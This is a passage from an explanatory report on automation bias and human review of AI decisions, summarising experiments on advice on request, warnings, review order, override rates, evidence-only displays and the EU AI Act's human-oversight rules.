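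### Advice on request

People who have to ask for advice might consult the AI only when they need it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested advice on request in *To Trust or to Think*, as one of three kinds of cognitive forcing. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, making their own choice or waiting 30 seconds.

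The three forcing designs together reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People with a high need for cognition, meaning they are motivated to think hard, benefited more than others, so these designs may least help the people who are least inclined to check an AI's answers.

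A drop in overreliance does not by itself show that people have become better at telling good advice from bad, since someone who ignored every suggestion would never over-rely. Yan's later experiment supports having people choose first, because it also measured what happened when the advice was good. It did not test advice on request.

Giving advice only on request cannot reduce anchoring much if people request it nearly every time. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose a model that got almost all of these questions wrong. In the experiments that counted requests, participants without money at stake asked for the model's advice on about five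 and a half of the six questions on average.

Having to request the advice made little difference. In one experiment without payment for accuracy, 32% of answers were "I don't know" or similar without AI, and 2% when people could request its advice. In a nearly identical experiment that displayed the advice automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. Across the experiments without payment, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it.

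Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. When they earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they requested advice on about four and a half to five questions. In the experiment that repeated these terms before every question, correct answers among people with access to the AI rose from 11% to 16%, and "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%. They still lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people with the same incentives but no AI.

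A point similar to Collins's about stated accuracy applies here. Most participants had probably received good answers from AI systems before, and they had little reason to suspect that this one would get questions about films wrong. Newer models answered several of the questions correctly. Because the advice was almost always wrong, the study cannot measure how well people tell good advice from bad. It does show that people can request bad advice about as readily as they accept it when they haven't asked for it.

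### Warnings

A warning is easier to add than any of these measures, and it leaves the workflow unchanged. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify images of fictitious tissue as having more dark or more light cells. Of the 60 samples, 10 had one particular mix of cells, and a simulated AI gave the wrong answer for all 10.

In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. On samples where the AI was wrong, students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those given no accuracy information. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. The groups did not differ on samples where the AI was right, so the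 warning appears to have helped students tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Unlike the COMPAS warning, it also included an error rate.

However, this task made it unusually easy to tell correct AI answers from wrong ones, because anyone who looked carefully at the cells could see the AI's errors. In harder tasks, a general warning does not help people identify which answers are wrong.

In this easy task, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors in the second experiment but had no significant effect on AI-assisted decisions in the third. In the third experiment, where the AI was wrong, people who had been warned misclassified 32% of the samples, people who had not been warned 35%, and people who worked without AI 4%. After the researchers switched the AI off, the error rates on samples of the same kind were 15%, 24% and 6%, in the same order.

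## Can a person who has seen the AI's answer still act as a check on it?

A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer can still catch some of its mistakes, but usually fewer than one who judges the case alone. Human review helps only if the reviewer is sometimes right when the AI is wrong, which requires a judgment at least partly independent of the AI's. Anchoring weakens that independence, because a reviewer who stays close to a wrong answer repeats some or all of the error.

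Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI gets 10% of cases wrong, and that a reviewer who judges the cases without seeing its answers catches 60% of those errors. Errors then go uncaught in 4% of all cases. If she catches only half as many, 30%, after seeing the AI's answers, that figure rises to 7%, even though the AI is just as accurate and she still reviews every case.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop when people judged material such as possibly deceptive AI answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The study used the most common answer of three raters for each item. On items that the model Sonnet got wrong, that answer was right 36.7% of the time when raters worked unaided and 20.6% when they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet. In a second method, the model Gemini split the task into parts and pre-filled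 the answers it was confident about. Accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy on items the model got right, which roughly offset the loss on items it got wrong. Overall accuracy therefore barely changed, at 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's. The comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the loss.

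### Confirming or changing the AI's assessment

In public agencies, an official often sees the AI system's assessment first and then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared this AI-first workflow with a human-first one in two online experiments with laypeople.

In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The AI-first group confirmed or changed the AI's rating, then gave their own judgment with the rating off the screen. The human-first group did the same two steps in reverse. Both groups could answer high, medium or low.

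In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of the human-first group judged correctly before seeing the rating, compared with 36.8% of the AI-first group, who had already seen it. When the human-first group then saw the rating and had to confirm or change their own judgment, only 43.2% gave the correct answer, so many people had given up a correct answer they had reached on their own. At the same step, 34.2% of the AI-first group answered correctly, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

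Of the 150 people who confirmed or changed the AI's wrong rating, only 25 kept it. The counts imply that 67 chose "medium", moving away from the AI's answer but not far enough, which is what anchoring would produce.

The second experiment had 260 participants, who gave their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's rating was wrong in three of the nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average guilt rating was 18.1 in the human-first group and 28.2 in the AI-first group. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8, respectively. The order made no significant difference when the AI was right.

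In Agudo and colleagues' study, with the AI's rating on the screen, 31.3% of the human-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group gave the correct answer in all three cases where the rating was wrong. Judging first again failed to protect the decision, although it did so in Yan's experiment with trainee teachers. One possible reason for the difference is that Agudo and colleagues' human-first group finished by confirming or changing the AI's rating, so the default was the AI's answer rather than their own.

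### What an override rate can and cannot show

An organization might check whether its reviewers are doing their job by counting how often they override the AI. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. This low rate may reflect rubber-stamping, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the officials should have disagreed.

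A high override rate can be just as misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about two-thirds of their overrides introduced an error.

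The participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice (9.7 / 25) and 28% of the correct advice (20.8 / 75). But correct advice was three times as common, so they lost more accuracy by rejecting it than they gained by rejecting wrong advice. Their final accuracy was 63.9%, below the AI's 75%.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, along with explanations. They overrode the AI less often than people who saw only its overall verdict (25.9% of trials against 35.1%) and were right more often (66.9% against 61.8%), but they rejected less of its wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The experiment found no reliable difference between its four versions in how often people corrected the AI, but the figures illustrate how reviewers can become more accurate overall while catching fewer of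 the AI's errors.

Two reviewers can override an AI equally often but differ in how many of its errors they correct. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no decisions and each reviewer overrides it in 10%. A reviewer who overrides only the wrong answers removes every error, while one who overrides at random corrects errors in 1% of cases and introduces errors in 9%. If the AI were wrong in only 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer would override it in 2%.

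To tell whether reviewers are an effective check, an organization has to measure separately how often they reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. This requires cases with known answers. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, 1,000 reviewed cases will contain only about 10 errors, and if reviewers catch 30% of them, that estimate will have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Planting 100 errors among the cases would reduce the standard error to about 5 points. The planted errors need to resemble the AI's natural ones, and if they are too frequent, reviewers may become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work.

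Reviewers can also record a judgment before they see the AI's answer. These records show how many errors the reviewers would have caught alone and how often they abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Mishra and colleagues' experiment had neither first judgments nor a group without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice made people worse at spotting overpriced cars.

### What the rules require and what people expect

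According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that lets overseers stay alert to the risk of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the systems' output, a tendency the law calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

Under the 2026 amendments, these rules apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

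Article 14 leaves most of the design open, including whether a reviewer should judge before seeing the AI's answer and what share of errors a reviewer should catch. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Checking separately keeps the two people from influencing each other, but both may still lean towards the AI's proposed match.

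Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty to enable awareness falls only on the companies that provide AI systems, while the organizations that use them control workload and training. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat giving notice as sufficient. The general warnings that Vicente and Matute tested had inconsistent effects, so a notice alone is unlikely to be enough. Detailed technical standards could require more, but according to the European Parliament timeline, only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

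Public opinion may put little pressure on organizations to make human review thorough. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments in which 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People generally see an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. Having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed this gap, though only partly among Black liberals, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation little scrutiny. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed process look legitimate.

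The threat of a lawsuit gives reviewers a reason to agree with the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's result already in view, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

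A recorded first reading could therefore protect a radiologist who disagrees with the AI, but the experiment cannot show whether jurors valued the independent judgment or just the extra effort. It also did not test whether reading twice prevents mistakes. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that the second reading takes more time, and that people judge radiologists less harshly when they know the AI's error rate.

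### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Another way to preserve some independence is to give reviewers the material the AI found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), as part of work on "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people supervise other AI systems. They asked online raters to check the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

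The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Showing raters only search results and quotations raised their average accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the assistant's verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw only the evidence did about as well as unaided raters, at 64.0% and 61.5%.

Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was right. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so they gained no significant advantage overall. Showing the verdict alone did not cause a significant drop. The drop appeared when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, perhaps because these made a wrong verdict more convincing.

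In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing only the evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing the full output with the AI's confidence now made raters less accurate on the low-confidence sentences.

### When independence costs accuracy

If an AI is much more accurate than its reviewer, a more independent reviewer may make the final decisions worse. The opening example can illustrate this with two more invented figures: the reviewer wrongly disagrees with 10% of the AI's correct answers when she judges alone, but with only 2% after seeing them. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 900 and wrong in 100.

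| Who decides | AI errors left in place | Correct answers overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer who sees the AI's answer | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Reviewer who judges alone | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Reviewer judges alone, a third person settles disagreements | 46 | 9 | 55 |

The independent reviewer catches the most AI errors, but if her judgment is final, the results are worse than with no reviewer. She becomes useful when a third person reviews the cases where she disagrees with the AI. The last row assumes that this person settles 90% of the 150 disagreements correctly, which may be optimistic if they also see the AI's answer.

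Agudo and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion and someone else examines the disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested a version of this on photographs of the back of the eye. An AI and a human read the images independently, and an arbitrator resolved disagreements. This required substantially less human work than using two human readers, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some settings.

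Organizations can also reserve human review for cases where people are likely to do better than the AI. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided raters. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' answers for only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters saw the AI's evidence.

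Whether a person can still check the AI after seeing its answer depends on whether they know when to distrust it. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, choosing between the human's answer and the AI's was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using whichever source was more accurate overall. A rule based on the AI's confidence also fails to send a person the errors that the AI makes confidently.

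Oversight can also shift from individual decisions to the whole system. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Ben Green's proposal to require an institution to justify and evaluate an AI system and submit it to democratic review. An evaluation across many cases could reveal, for example, that a system makes more errors for one group of people, which someone reviewing one case at a time might never notice. But it might not catch an individual error before it harmed someone.
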